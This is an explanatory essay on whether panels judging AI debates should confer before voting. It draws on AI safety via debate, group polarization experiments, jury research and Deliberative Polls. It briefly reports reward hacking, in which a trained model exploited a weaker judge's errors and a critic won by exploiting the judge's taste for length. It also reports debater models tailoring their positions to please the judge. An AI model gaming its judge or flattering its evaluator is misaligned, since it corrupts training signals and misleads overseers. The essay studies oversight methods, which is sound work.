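# Group polarization and deliberative moderation when judges of AI debates confer before voting

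## How panels judge AI debates, and what conferring can change

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge can be a person or a large language model (an LLM judge). Sometimes a panel of several judges hears the same debate, and the organizers combine the judges' votes into one verdict.

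Anyone who sets up a panel has to decide whether the judges may confer before they vote, and findings on group discussion conflict. In studies of group polarization, discussion tends to push groups toward extremes. In studies of Deliberative Polls, participants come out better informed and no more extreme. Organizers of these polls survey a random sample of people, brief them, assign them to moderated small groups, give them access to experts and then survey them again in confidence. Whether judges confer matters most for contested value questions, which have no answer key and on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently.

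### How a debate produces a verdict

In the basic game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then reads the transcript and decides who won. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never has to compare every destination or know anything about passports beforehand.

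The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, an agent trained to win ends up telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Developers use the verdicts as the training signal, rewarding the winner of each debate. After many debates, the model can answer questions without debating. Developers can also use verdicts to check finished work. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a scheme in which developers would accept an AI-written research paper only if it passed several debates in a row.

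Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. If the model is trained on verdicts from panels that conferred, it will also learn any effect that conferring had on those verdicts and apply it to debates that no human reads.

Debate training now works on at least one kind of task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's errors. This reward hacking raised its scores while its answers got worse. Adding a critic that argued against the solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the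 model was trained directly on the correct answers. The critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored length.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people AI debates about little-known developments in science and technology. The share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no such gain.

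### Questions without an answer key

Both experiments count correct answers, so they need questions whose answers are already known. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need a method like debate, but they chose mathematics because they could check the answers. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether debate got the answer right. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and working up to value-laden ones.

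In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gathered 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which the four debating models took consistent positions. Since they could not compute the judge's accuracy, they recorded how often each debater won, which measures persuasion but not whether the better answer won. When told about a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own earlier answers, the models tended to choose the side the judge would like. So debaters may well adapt to whoever sits on the panel.

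Suppose an AI company has to decide whether its model should tell parents when a teenager confides a plan to run away. One debater argues for telling and the other against. Some of their dispute is factual, such as whether teenagers stop confiding once they learn that the model reports them, and a debater who lies about these facts risks being exposed by the opponent. But even when both debaters are honest, two judges can accept every fact in the transcript and still disagree, because one puts the child's immediate safety first and the other puts the child's trust first, or fears what the child would face at home. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem, granting that someone could trust debate to settle whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions.

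Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as a remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Irving and Askell point to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and the judges err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and the advantage grows with the size of the panel. If each is more likely to be wrong, a majority is wrong even more often. This argument applies only to questions that have a right answer. On a contested value question, there is a different reason to use a panel. A single judge's verdict mostly reflects that judge's values, whereas a random panel is a small sample of the public's. If 60 percent of the public favored telling the parents, a lone judge would oppose it four times in ten, and a majority of nine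 independent judges would oppose it a little over one time in four.

Suppose the company draws nine citizens at random. Each reads the debate about the teenager and gives a rating from 0 (strongly against telling the parents) to 10 (strongly for). A rating above 5 counts as a vote for telling, and a rating below 5 counts as a vote against. The vote share is the fraction of judges who favor one side, and the verdict is the majority's yes or no. Panels that split 5–4 and 9–0 for the same side reach the same verdict with very different vote shares.

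### Three procedures

Under an independent vote, each of the nine judges rates the question without knowing what the others think. Kenton and colleagues do something similar with their LLM judge, sampling it eight times and averaging the votes, so a solution that wins six of the eight earns a reward of 0.75. Unlike nine strangers, the eight samples share the same biases because they come from one model.

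Conferring, or deliberation, means that the judges discuss the case after the debate and before the vote that counts. The AI systems add nothing once the debate ends.

In vote-discuss-vote, the judges vote privately, confer, and then vote privately again. It takes the most time of the three and is the only one that records what the discussion changed. Time is a constraint, since Irving and Askell thought training might need thousands to tens of thousands of people to make millions of short judgments.

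### What discussion can do to nine ratings

Suppose that right after the debate, before they talk to each other, the nine citizens privately give ratings of 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10. Seven favor telling the parents, two oppose it, and the average rating is 7.

Group polarization is a move of the group's average opinion, after discussion, further toward the extreme it already leaned to. This panel leaned toward 10, so it polarizes if its average rises:

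- Before: 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 (average 7)
- After: 4, 6, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 (average 8)

A panel that started at an average of 3 would polarize by dropping to 2.

Moderation is a move of the average toward the middle of the scale, which here is 5:

- Before: 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 (average 7)
- After: 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 (average 6)

Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinions within the group, whichever way the average moves. It can happen while the average stays exactly where it was:

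- Before: 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 (average 7, standard deviation 2.2)
- After: 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 (average 7, standard deviation 0.7)

The standard deviation is roughly a judge's typical distance from the average. It also falls in the two earlier illustrations, to 1.8 in the polarized panel and 1.5 in the moderated one, so homogenization can accompany a shift in either direction. Anyone who tracks only averages can easily overlook homogenization. In this last panel, the average stayed the same, but both dissenters switched sides and the vote went from 7–2 to 9–0.

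Choice shift concerns panels that must agree on a single answer. It is the difference between the group's joint decision and the average or median of its members' earlier private opinions:

- Private ratings before discussion: average 7, median 7
- Joint rating that the panel agrees on: 9 (a choice shift of 2 points)

The nine might still average 7 if someone asked them privately the next day. They would then have made a more extreme decision without holding more extreme opinions, so group polarization in the sense above would not have occurred. If a procedure ends in private ballots, there can be no choice shift because there is no joint decision, but the discussion can still change each judge's own rating.

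Group polarization happens inside one group, which may well end up more united than it began. In newspapers and everyday use, "polarization" usually means two camps drifting apart, as when supporters of two parties agree on less and less. Group polarization can contribute to that drift through enclaves, which are discussion groups whose members all start on the same side. If discussion moves one enclave's average from 3 to 2 and another's from 7 to 8, each has undergone group polarization, and the gap between them has widened from 4 points to 6. Drawing judges at random makes enclaves less likely but does not rule them out. On a question where 80 percent of the public leans the same way, about 13 percent of randomly drawn nine-person panels would consist entirely of people from that side.

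### An open question with a missing assumption

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, an agenda of research problems the institute wants people to work on, lists the question of whether letting human raters discuss their preferences before they rate an AI system's output improves alignment. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that UK AISI runs with governments, companies and philanthropies, offers money for work on it. The question goes back to Irving and Askell, who asked in 2019 whether teams of judges do better than individuals, and whether several people talking an answer through might beat a plain majority vote. They argued that such questions are about human psychology and that only experiments on people can answer them. They called for social scientists to get involved because they thought machine learning researchers lacked the training to run those experiments well.

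UK AISI's version assumes that the outputs under judgment have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if the raters cannot see it right away. Under that assumption, conferring "improves" judgment if it brings raters closer to the true quality. The running-away question does not meet this condition, and neither do contested value questions generally. The institute's 2025 debate scheme avoids the issue by excluding questions that involve value judgments. Excluding them permanently would be hard, since Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

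One possible substitute for the missing answer key is the full-consideration attitude, the opinion a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Irving and Askell define alignment similarly, as the answer people would give without their biases, ignorance and lack of time. By this standard, a panel does well if its ratings move closer to its members' full-consideration attitudes. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so any evidence that a procedure brings people closer to them is indirect. Irving and Askell also expect people to keep disagreeing about what is good even after full reflection, so a panel moving toward unanimity is not necessarily improving. They suggest that an AI system can usually fall back on inaction where disagreement persists. That does not help much in the teenager's case, because saying nothing to the parents is one of the two answers under debate.

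### The three positions

Advocates of the independent vote want the nine judges to rate the debate without conferring. They see the panel as a sample of the public that loses value once its members influence one another. Advocates of conferring care more about considered opinion than first reactions. They expect judges to catch each other's misreadings of the transcript and to raise concerns that neither debater mentioned. The third camp favors vote-discuss-vote. They argue that the private first ballot preserves the judges' independent opinions and the second adds what they learned from each other.

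The underlying disagreement is about whether a vote on values should measure what the public thinks now or what it would think after more reflection. The other disagreements are largely empirical. The camps differ on whether people change their ratings in discussion because they heard a good reason or because they want to fit in, and on whether a moderator, a mixed panel and a secret ballot are enough to prevent group polarization. They also differ on how much judges have left to tell each other once two capable debaters have argued both sides. Most experiments with panels that judge AI debates use factual questions, and it is unclear how far those results apply to questions about values. It is also unclear whether a shift of a point or so on a ten-point scale would change many verdicts.

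## The case for voting without discussion

The case for keeping judges apart draws on six decades of experiments in which discussion moved groups further in the direction they already leaned. It also draws on jury research, where critics of deliberation argue that nine opinions are worth much more than one only if nine people formed them separately.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

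Before 1961, the usual view was that committees compromise and so avoid risk. *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961), a master's thesis at MIT, tested that view on male graduate students of industrial management. According to *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999), the students first read twelve problems. In one, a person with a secure lifetime job could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and each student wrote down the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. A student who wrote 5 in 10 was accepting more risk than one who wrote 8 in 10. The students then talked in groups until they agreed on one answer. Finally, each student answered privately again, knowing that this answer could differ from the group's.

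Stoner found a choice shift: twelve of the thirteen groups tended to settle on riskier answers than their members' median before the discussion. What people thought on their own also changed, with 39 percent of private answers becoming riskier, 16 percent becoming more cautious and 45 percent staying the same.

Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, used a similar set of twelve problems and found no shift among people who answered them twice without discussion. This suggests that seeing a problem a second time does not by itself make people bolder. Among people who did discuss the problems, private answers shifted as much as the group decisions, and the shift was still there two to six weeks later.

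Psychologists called the effect the risky shift, a misleading name because some problems reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Looking back at Stoner's data, researchers noticed that groups shifted most toward risk on problems where the students had already leaned that way, and hardly shifted on problems where they had begun near the middle of the scale. Discussion seemed to push groups further in the direction they already leaned.

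If so, the effect should appear on questions that have nothing to do with risk. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) looked for it in political attitudes and named it group polarization. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, they studied 140 male secondary school students in France, who began with a favorable view of President de Gaulle and an unfavorable view of Americans. The students gave their opinions alone, then agreed on a group answer, then gave their opinions alone again. They ended up more favorable to de Gaulle and more hostile to Americans. According to EBSCO's overview of the field, the pair also found that polarization is likely when people feel personally involved in the topic. This is a problem for panels that judge contested value questions, such as whether a machine should report a teenager to the parents, because few people are indifferent to them.

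David Myers and George Bishop tested what happens when like-minded people talk only to each other. They grouped American high school students by whether their racial prejudice was relatively high or low, then had each group discuss racial issues, such as whether property rights should outweigh open housing. Prejudice rose in the high-prejudice groups and fell in the low-prejudice groups.

In 1976 Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the experiments in *The Group Polarization Phenomenon*. They discussed several explanations, and the two that lasted were that group members learn new arguments from each other and that they adjust their positions after comparing themselves with the others. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg statistically pooled the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and concluded that both processes contribute and that the effect of arguments tends to be larger.

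### How a leaning group comes to lean further

The first explanation, persuasive arguments theory, assumes that people's positions depend on the arguments they know. Take three judges who have read the debate about the teenager and lean toward telling the parents. All three know the same argument against it, that teenagers will stop confiding in the model. Each also knows two arguments for telling that the others have not thought of:

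- The first judge thinks that a teenager alone at night is in danger, and that the parents can go out and search while the model cannot.
- The second thinks that a teenager who announces a plan may be hoping someone will stop it, and that the parents may know about a health problem the model has never heard of.
- The third worries that the teenager is going to meet a stranger from the internet, and that a younger sibling might come along.

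Suppose the judges treat all arguments as equally strong and rate the question by the share of arguments that favor telling. Before they talk, each knows two arguments for telling and one against, which gives a rating of about 6.7 out of 10. After they have shared everything, each knows six for and the same one against, and the rating rises to about 8.6. It rises because the arguments for telling were spread across the panel, so each judge learned four new ones, while every judge already knew the argument against.

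Each judge in this example heard four relevant considerations for the first time and reasonably took them into account. The problem is which arguments they heard. A panel that leans toward one side knows mostly arguments for that side, so its members mostly share those. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, calls this a limited argument pool. If the company had drawn three judges who leaned the other way, each with two arguments of their own against telling and the same one in favor, their ratings would have fallen from about 3.3 to about 1.4. The two panels would have read the same transcript and reasoned in the same way, but finished more than seven points apart.

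There is some evidence that people count arguments roughly like this. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) reports an experiment on the exchange of information in which both the persuasiveness and the number of arguments affected how far opinions moved. A version of the theory in which people average the strength of the arguments they hear could not explain the effect of number. In the example above, all the arguments are equally strong and only their number changes.

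The second explanation, social comparison, is that people want to look good to others and to themselves, which often means being slightly ahead of the group in a direction the group approves of. A judge who takes pride in being protective of children might guess that the others will say 6, and so say 7. If the others also average 7, the judge is no more protective than the rest of the group and moves to 8. When several judges do this at once, the average rises, even if no one has heard a new argument.

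Sunstein reports an experiment by Teger and Pruitt in which people who learned each other's positions without discussing them shifted toward risk about half as much as people who talked. This suggests that arguments explain only part of the shift. Vanity could explain the rest, but Sunstein points out that people may also take others' positions as evidence about the right answer.

A variant of this explanation says that people conform to the typical member of their group. At first this seems to predict movement toward the average, which would leave the average where it was. But on this theory, the typical member is the one who differs least from the rest of the group and most from its opponents. Take four judges at 6, 7, 8 and 9, who average 7.5, and imagine that they think of their opponents as sitting at 3. Dividing each judge's distance from the opponents by their average distance from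 the other three judges gives a score for how typical they are:

| Judge's rating | Distance from opponents | Average distance from the other judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The judge at 8 is the most typical, and if the others conform to that judge, the average rises from 7.5 to 8. Sunstein thinks this account fits the data best when people can easily tell who belongs to their group and who doesn't. Nine strangers drawn at random may not think of themselves as a group, at least until the discussion reveals who is on which side.

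Repetition also seems to contribute to polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who expressed their opinion repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. If that holds for panels, judges could polarize even when they have nothing new to tell each other. Sunstein mentions another possible explanation, which nobody had tested directly when he wrote: people may understate their views at first for fear of seeming extreme, and speak more freely once they hear others agree. In that case, private ratings given before a discussion would be less sincere than those given after it.

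Psychologists argued for years about whether arguments alone were enough to polarize a group. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that they are, against Sanders and Baron, who held that social comparison supplies the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. A companion study, *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, tested the two theories by splitting groups into two opposed camps of similar size. The camps should drift apart if people mainly compare themselves with their own side, but move closer if they mainly respond to arguments, because each camp hears new ones from the other. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the camps moved much closer, with only a small amount of ordinary polarization. This result favors the argument theory, but it may not hold for every topic. Sunstein cites an experiment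 by Cason and Mui on how much money people would give up for fairness, which is closer to a question of values. It found support for social influence and none for persuasive arguments.

Both explanations should concern anyone setting up a panel. If comparison drives the shift, the ratings change for reasons unrelated to the teenager. If arguments drive it, the reasons are relevant, but which ones come up depends on who happened to be picked for the panel.

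### The Colorado experiment

Most of the early experiments used students and made-up dilemmas. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie came closer to a citizen panel in an experiment published in 2007. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and formed ten groups of like-minded residents from the same city. Participants first recorded their opinions on global warming, affirmative action and same-sex unions privately. Each group then had 15 minutes to discuss each issue, with instructions to seek a consensus, and afterward participants recorded their opinions privately again.

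In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group's average opinion moved further in the direction it already leaned. If each discussion had been equally likely to go either way, 26 or more would do so about three times in 100,000. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the same ten groups held three discussions each, but chance is still a poor explanation.

The groups also became more uniform. The median standard deviation within a group fell by about 40 percent, from 1.17 to 0.69. Fifteen minutes of discussion per issue widened the average gap between the two cities from 4.59 to 6.24 points, on a scale that ran up to 10.

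All of these figures come from the private ratings. A secret ballot afterward is only a partial defense of conferring. It lets judges who went along with the group to keep the peace vote for what they really think, but it cannot undo a real change of mind, whatever caused it. The people in Colorado gave private ratings after their discussion, and their averages still moved. Stoner and Wallach's group had already found the same shift in private answers.

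The Colorado numbers probably don't apply directly to a panel of judges. Schkade and colleagues formed groups of like-minded people, whereas a random panel usually contains people from both sides. They also told the groups to seek consensus, which encourages members to converge, but a panel that decides by majority vote doesn't need consensus. Like-minded groups have not always polarized in experiments with other rules. The study is better evidence of how free discussion can affect people who agree in a short time than of what nine randomly drawn citizens would do.

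US federal appeals judges, who sit in panels of three, provide a rough parallel. In 2003, Schkade and Sunstein found that Republican appointees voted far more conservatively when the other two judges were also Republican appointees than when at least one was a Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees showed the same pattern in reverse. Unlike the Colorado participants, these judges voted openly, so some may have gone along with colleagues without changing their minds.

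### Why the direction of the shift matters

Sunstein calls group polarization a law, but he treats it as a statistical regularity with exceptions. An evenly split group often moves toward the middle, and so does a group that hears strong new arguments against its initial lean. On his account, the shift is also larger when members like each other, see themselves as similar or share an identity.

A more extreme view is not necessarily wrong. Extremity in these experiments is only a position on the experimenter's scale, and Sunstein grants that discussion among like-minded people can help develop views that the wider society has unjustly suppressed. The stronger objection is that discussion pushes groups that lean toward telling the parents further toward it, and groups that lean against it further away. If it pushed every group toward telling, one might conclude that people favor telling once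 they have thought about it. Sunstein asks why anyone should consider shifts in opposite directions an improvement.

Suppose the company draws two panels from the same public to judge the same debate, and by chance one averages 6 and the other 4. After conferring, they average 7 and 3. If their members had unlimited information and time to reflect, two random samples of the same public should on average reach about the same score. Since the panels moved apart, at least one of them must have moved further from that score. Independent voting would have left a two-point difference due to chance, and conferring doubled it.

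### Hedden's argument against jury deliberation

In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, the philosopher Hedden argues that juries should stop deliberating. Hedden knows of no jurisdiction whose juries do not deliberate. Much of the legal support for deliberation comes from the rule that verdicts must be unanimous, since twelve people who never talk will rarely all agree. Hedden would drop that rule. A panel that judges an AI debate by majority vote does not have it, so one of the main reasons for deliberation does not apply.

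Courts also hope that jurors will correct each other's memories of the trial. Hedden cites a study of mock juries by Pritchard and Keenan in which deliberation improved memory only slightly and made jurors more confident whether or not they were right. Judges of an AI debate have the transcript in front of them, so discussion should help their memory even less.

Hedden's theoretical objection is that deliberation destroys the independence between judges' errors that Condorcet's theorem requires. When judges talk, one persuasive judge can lead several others into the same mistake, and that mistake is then counted several times in the vote.

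Hedden uses a result by Dietrich and List to address the objection that jurors are never independent, because they all watched the same trial. When jurors share the same evidence and do not confer, adding more of them makes the majority ever more likely to read that evidence correctly. The majority can still be wrong about guilt, but in the limit only because the evidence itself is misleading. The same limit applies to AI debate. Keeping the judges apart prevents them from passing errors to each other, but if neither debater mentions a crucial fact, all the judges will miss it, however many there are.

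Independence also matters on a contested value question, where the panel serves as a sample of the public. If every pair of judges' ratings has a correlation of *r*, a standard statistical formula shows that the average of *n* ratings gives as much information about the public as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ratings would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.25, that comes to three independent ratings, and a unanimous ballot would not reveal the loss.

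### Information cascades

Discussion can lead a group to the wrong answer even if everyone is perfectly rational and nobody feels pressure. Hedden illustrates this with an experiment by Anderson and Holt (1997). An urn contains either two red balls and one white, or two white balls and one red. One after another, people privately draw a ball, put it back and announce which color they think is in the majority. Each person hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see the earlier draws.

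If the first two people both draw red and announce the red urn, a third person who draws white has two pieces of evidence for the red urn and one for the white urn, so they sensibly announce red. The fourth person learns nothing from this, because the third would have said red whatever they had drawn. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says red, and so does everyone after them. In this information cascade, people's own draws no longer affect what they announce from the third person on, so the whole group's agreement is based on only two draws.

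A single draw points to the right urn two times in three. If nine people each write down their guess without hearing the others, the majority is right about 86 percent of the time. If they announce their guesses in turn, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own draw, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time. The nine people hold the same information in both cases, but they mostly fail to use it when they guess in turn.

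Hedden admits that jurors have little private information of this kind, beyond the different parts of the trial that each remembers. Judges of an AI debate have even less, because they can all consult the same transcript. But Hedden thinks an early show of hands can still start a cascade, because people reasonably take the first few opinions as evidence. Sunstein expects cascades on moral questions too. Someone who is undecided about affirmative action may adopt the view of the first person to speak. A third person who mildly disagrees may then give way to the two of them, and a fourth would have to be very confident to disagree with all three. Cascades should be weaker among people who are sure of their own opinion, so a panel is most susceptible on questions its members have never thought about, which probably include whether an AI model should report a teenager to the parents.

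Anderson and Holt's participants could announce only a verdict. If they had been allowed to say what color they drew, all nine could have pooled their evidence and been right 86 percent of the time. Real discussions allow people to give reasons, so the experiment is stronger evidence against straw polls and opening rounds of opinion than against discussion itself.

### Social pressure

People also go along with a group when they don't believe it is right. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, which Sunstein describes, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth in length. They normally made errors less than 1 percent of the time. When Asch seated them with confederates who all gave the same wrong answer aloud, errors rose to 36.8 percent, and 70 percent of participants went along with the group at least once in twelve questions. One confederate had no effect. Two raised the error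 rate to 13.6 percent and three raised it to 31.8 percent, but larger groups raised it little further. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by three quarters.

Asch's participants did not discuss their answers, and there could hardly have been a good argument for the wrong line. Their errors dropped sharply in versions of the experiment where they could answer in private, so the study mainly shows what people will say in front of others. On a panel that ends with a secret ballot, the pressure to conform affects the discussion more than the vote. It influences who speaks up and which objections the others hear. A lone dissenter on a panel of nine is in the same position as an Asch participant when nobody else has given the right answer.

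Hedden cites evidence from real juries. Waters and Hans (2009) surveyed about 3,500 jurors in four large urban courts, all of which required unanimity. On 38 percent of the juries, at least one juror reported that they would have decided against the jury's overall verdict if deciding alone. The share rises to 54 percent when disagreement on individual charges is included.

These figures count juries, not jurors. If dissenters were scattered at random over juries of twelve, about one juror in 25 would be enough to produce the 38 percent. The figures also don't show why the dissenters gave in. Hedden thinks social pressure is a plausible explanation but allows that some may just have wanted to get home for dinner. These jurors also had to agree on a verdict, while members of a panel that votes by secret ballot can go on disagreeing. Still, the survey shows that a unanimous verdict after discussion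 often hides a disagreement, so it will sometimes be wrong to read a conferring panel's joint verdict as nine separate endorsements.

Discussion puts more pressure on some people than on others. Hedden cites research showing that men speak more than women on juries, that jurors of higher social status take part more than others, and that both groups are overrepresented among elected forepersons. This imbalance wastes knowledge on factual questions, and on questions of values it also undermines the reason for drawing citizens at random. Nine private ballots count nine people equally, whereas in a discussion the most fluent members of the panel can influence several votes besides their own, and their values may differ from those of quieter members.

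Hedden adds that deliberation can amplify biases the jurors already share, such as prejudice from pretrial publicity, and may make verdicts less predictable, as it did for damage awards in mock civil trials. Hedden would replace deliberation with a secret ballot, an average of the jurors' private estimates of the probability of guilt, or a procedure that passes anonymous judgments back to the group for revision. The first two could be used for an independent vote on an AI debate, by counting the nine judges' ballots or averaging their ratings.

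### When conferring could still be worth it

Hedden concedes that none of this proves that groups do better without discussion. Condorcet's theorem applies to independent judges, and it does not imply that they will outperform judges who are not independent. Discussion may make each judge more competent by clearing up a misunderstanding or bringing in someone's expertise, and that gain could outweigh the harm from reduced independence. Hedden calls this an empirical question and is pessimistic about discussion given the evidence.

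Suppose each of nine judges has a 60 percent chance of answering a factual question correctly. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. If they confer and always end up unanimous, the panel is exactly as reliable as any one member, so discussion has to raise each judge's accuracy from 60 percent to about 73 percent to match independent voting. A smaller improvement is enough if the judges remain partly independent. Such gains are large but not absurd, particularly when one judge has noticed a decisive flaw in a debater's argument and can explain it to the other eight.

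The same case for conferring is harder to make on a contested value question. Its advocates can't show that judges became more accurate, only that they became better informed or thought harder, and they have to argue that this outweighs any distortion from the group. Advocates of independent voting can accept that judges could learn from each other and still argue that the company should put whatever judges need to know into the debate itself, where every panel will see it, so that it doesn't depend on who is on the panel.

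They can also point out that the time spent on discussion could go to more judges. Hedden notes that conferring works only in small groups, while a vote can include as many people as the budget allows. If reading the debate takes half an hour and discussing it takes another half hour, the company could hire 17 independent judges for less than the cost of nine who confer. If 60 percent of the public favors telling the parents, going from nine independent judges to 17 raises the chance of that verdict from about 73 percent to about 80 percent. A company that only wants to know what the public already thinks would do better to spend the half hour on more judges. Conferring is worth its cost only if the company wants to know what people would think after hearing from each other, and if what they hear improves their judgment more than the group distorts it.

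## The case for discussion before the vote

Advocates of conferring argue that discussion under good conditions improves judges' opinions. Their main evidence comes from the political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, who have run and studied Deliberative Polls with colleagues for three decades.

### Thin opinions

The argument begins with a doubt that private first votes reflect much thought. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, borrow the idea of rational ignorance from the economist Anthony Downs. One opinion among millions changes almost nothing, so most people have little reason to study trade policy or weigh the arguments about it. When they do discuss politics, they mostly talk to people who agree with them. They will still answer a pollster's question, even if they have hardly thought about it. An AI company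 would learn little of value from nine private votes of this kind, even though the votes would be independent.

Judges' first ratings of an AI debate can be hasty, even though the judges have just read a case for each side and so know more than someone answering a phone poll. A judge might picture their own sixteen-year-old and rate telling the parents an 8. Then another judge, who ran away at fifteen, says that an aunt talked them into coming home and that their parents would have made things worse. Neither debater had mentioned other relatives. The first judge still cares about the same things but is now less sure that telling the parents is the way to protect them, and lowers the rating to a 6.

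Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, would describe this as movement toward the judge's full-consideration attitude, which they define as the attitude that best fits a person's own values and interests. They expect such movement from deliberation, by which they mean a discussion where people exchange relevant arguments, hear more than one side, respond to each other and reconsider their own positions with an open mind. In everyday conversation, people usually know little about the issue and avoid disagreements, so Luskin and colleagues regard studies of it as poor evidence about deliberation, which they think usually happens only when someone organizes it.

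### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s as an improvement on ordinary polling and held the first Deliberative Poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). A large American one, called America in One Room, took place in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. It went through these steps, most of which should prevent a particular distortion:

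1. The organizers draw a random sample and survey it before anyone has seen any materials. For Dallas, the research organization NORC recruited 526 registered voters. A random sample should include people from every side, whereas a meeting that is open to all tends to attract those with strong views. Organizers also pay participants and cover their travel, so that people with little interest in politics come too.
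2. Participants receive a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. In Dallas, experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked it for balance. The briefing should prevent a limited argument pool, because even a group that leans one way has the other side's arguments in front of it.
3. The organizers assign people to small groups at random, which makes enclaves unlikely. Moderators make sure that each group covers the arguments on both sides. They also encourage quiet members, restrain talkative ones and keep their own views to themselves, so that confident or high-status people don't take over.
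4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The experts can correct mistakes that nobody in the group would have caught.
5. The groups hold no votes or shows of hands, and they don't have to reach a verdict. Participants can say what a policy would do, and why that would be good or bad, without announcing which side they are on. This should prevent information cascades and pressure to give in.
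6. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again in confidence, so they can disagree with their whole group without anyone there finding out. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussion.

A company could copy most of this for a panel of nine. It could draw the judges at random, use the debate as the briefing, hire a moderator, forbid shows of hands and end with a secret ballot. But the judges would have no experts to question after the debate, and they would probably get an hour or so instead of a weekend. The Dallas event also had about forty small groups, so the peculiarities of any one group mostly averaged out, which can't happen with a single panel.

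### Twenty-one polls

Luskin and colleagues collected data from 21 Deliberative Polls to find out how often discussion distorts opinion. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, and the rest in the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. Sixteen were face to face and five online. In total, 5,736 people in 372 small groups discussed 139 issues. The data contain 2,601 group-issue pairs, each consisting of one group's opinions on one issue.

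The researchers scored every opinion from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, so a rating of 7 out of 10 becomes 0.7. They then calculated three quantities for each group-issue pair:

- Homogenization is the standard deviation of the group's opinions before discussion minus the standard deviation after it.
- Polarization is the distance that the group's average moved toward the end it leaned to, with moderation counted as negative.
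- Domination is the distance that the group's average moved toward the initial average of its socially advantaged members. Movement away from them gets a minus sign.

They measured advantage in four ways: being male, having more education than the median participant, having a higher income than the median participant, and all three together.

The nine citizens whose average rating for telling the parents rose from 7 to 8 have a polarization of 0.1. If the men among them had started with an average of 9, the same rise would also count as domination of 0.1. The nine citizens whose average stayed at 7 while their standard deviation fell from 2.2 to 0.7 have a polarization of zero and a homogenization of about 0.15.

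The 2,601 group-issue pairs showed much smaller effects on average:

| | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination (four measures) | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Groups moderated slightly more often than they polarized, and on average they moved about a fifth of a point toward the middle of a ten-point scale. In the Colorado experiment, by contrast, like-minded groups polarized in 26 of 30 discussions.

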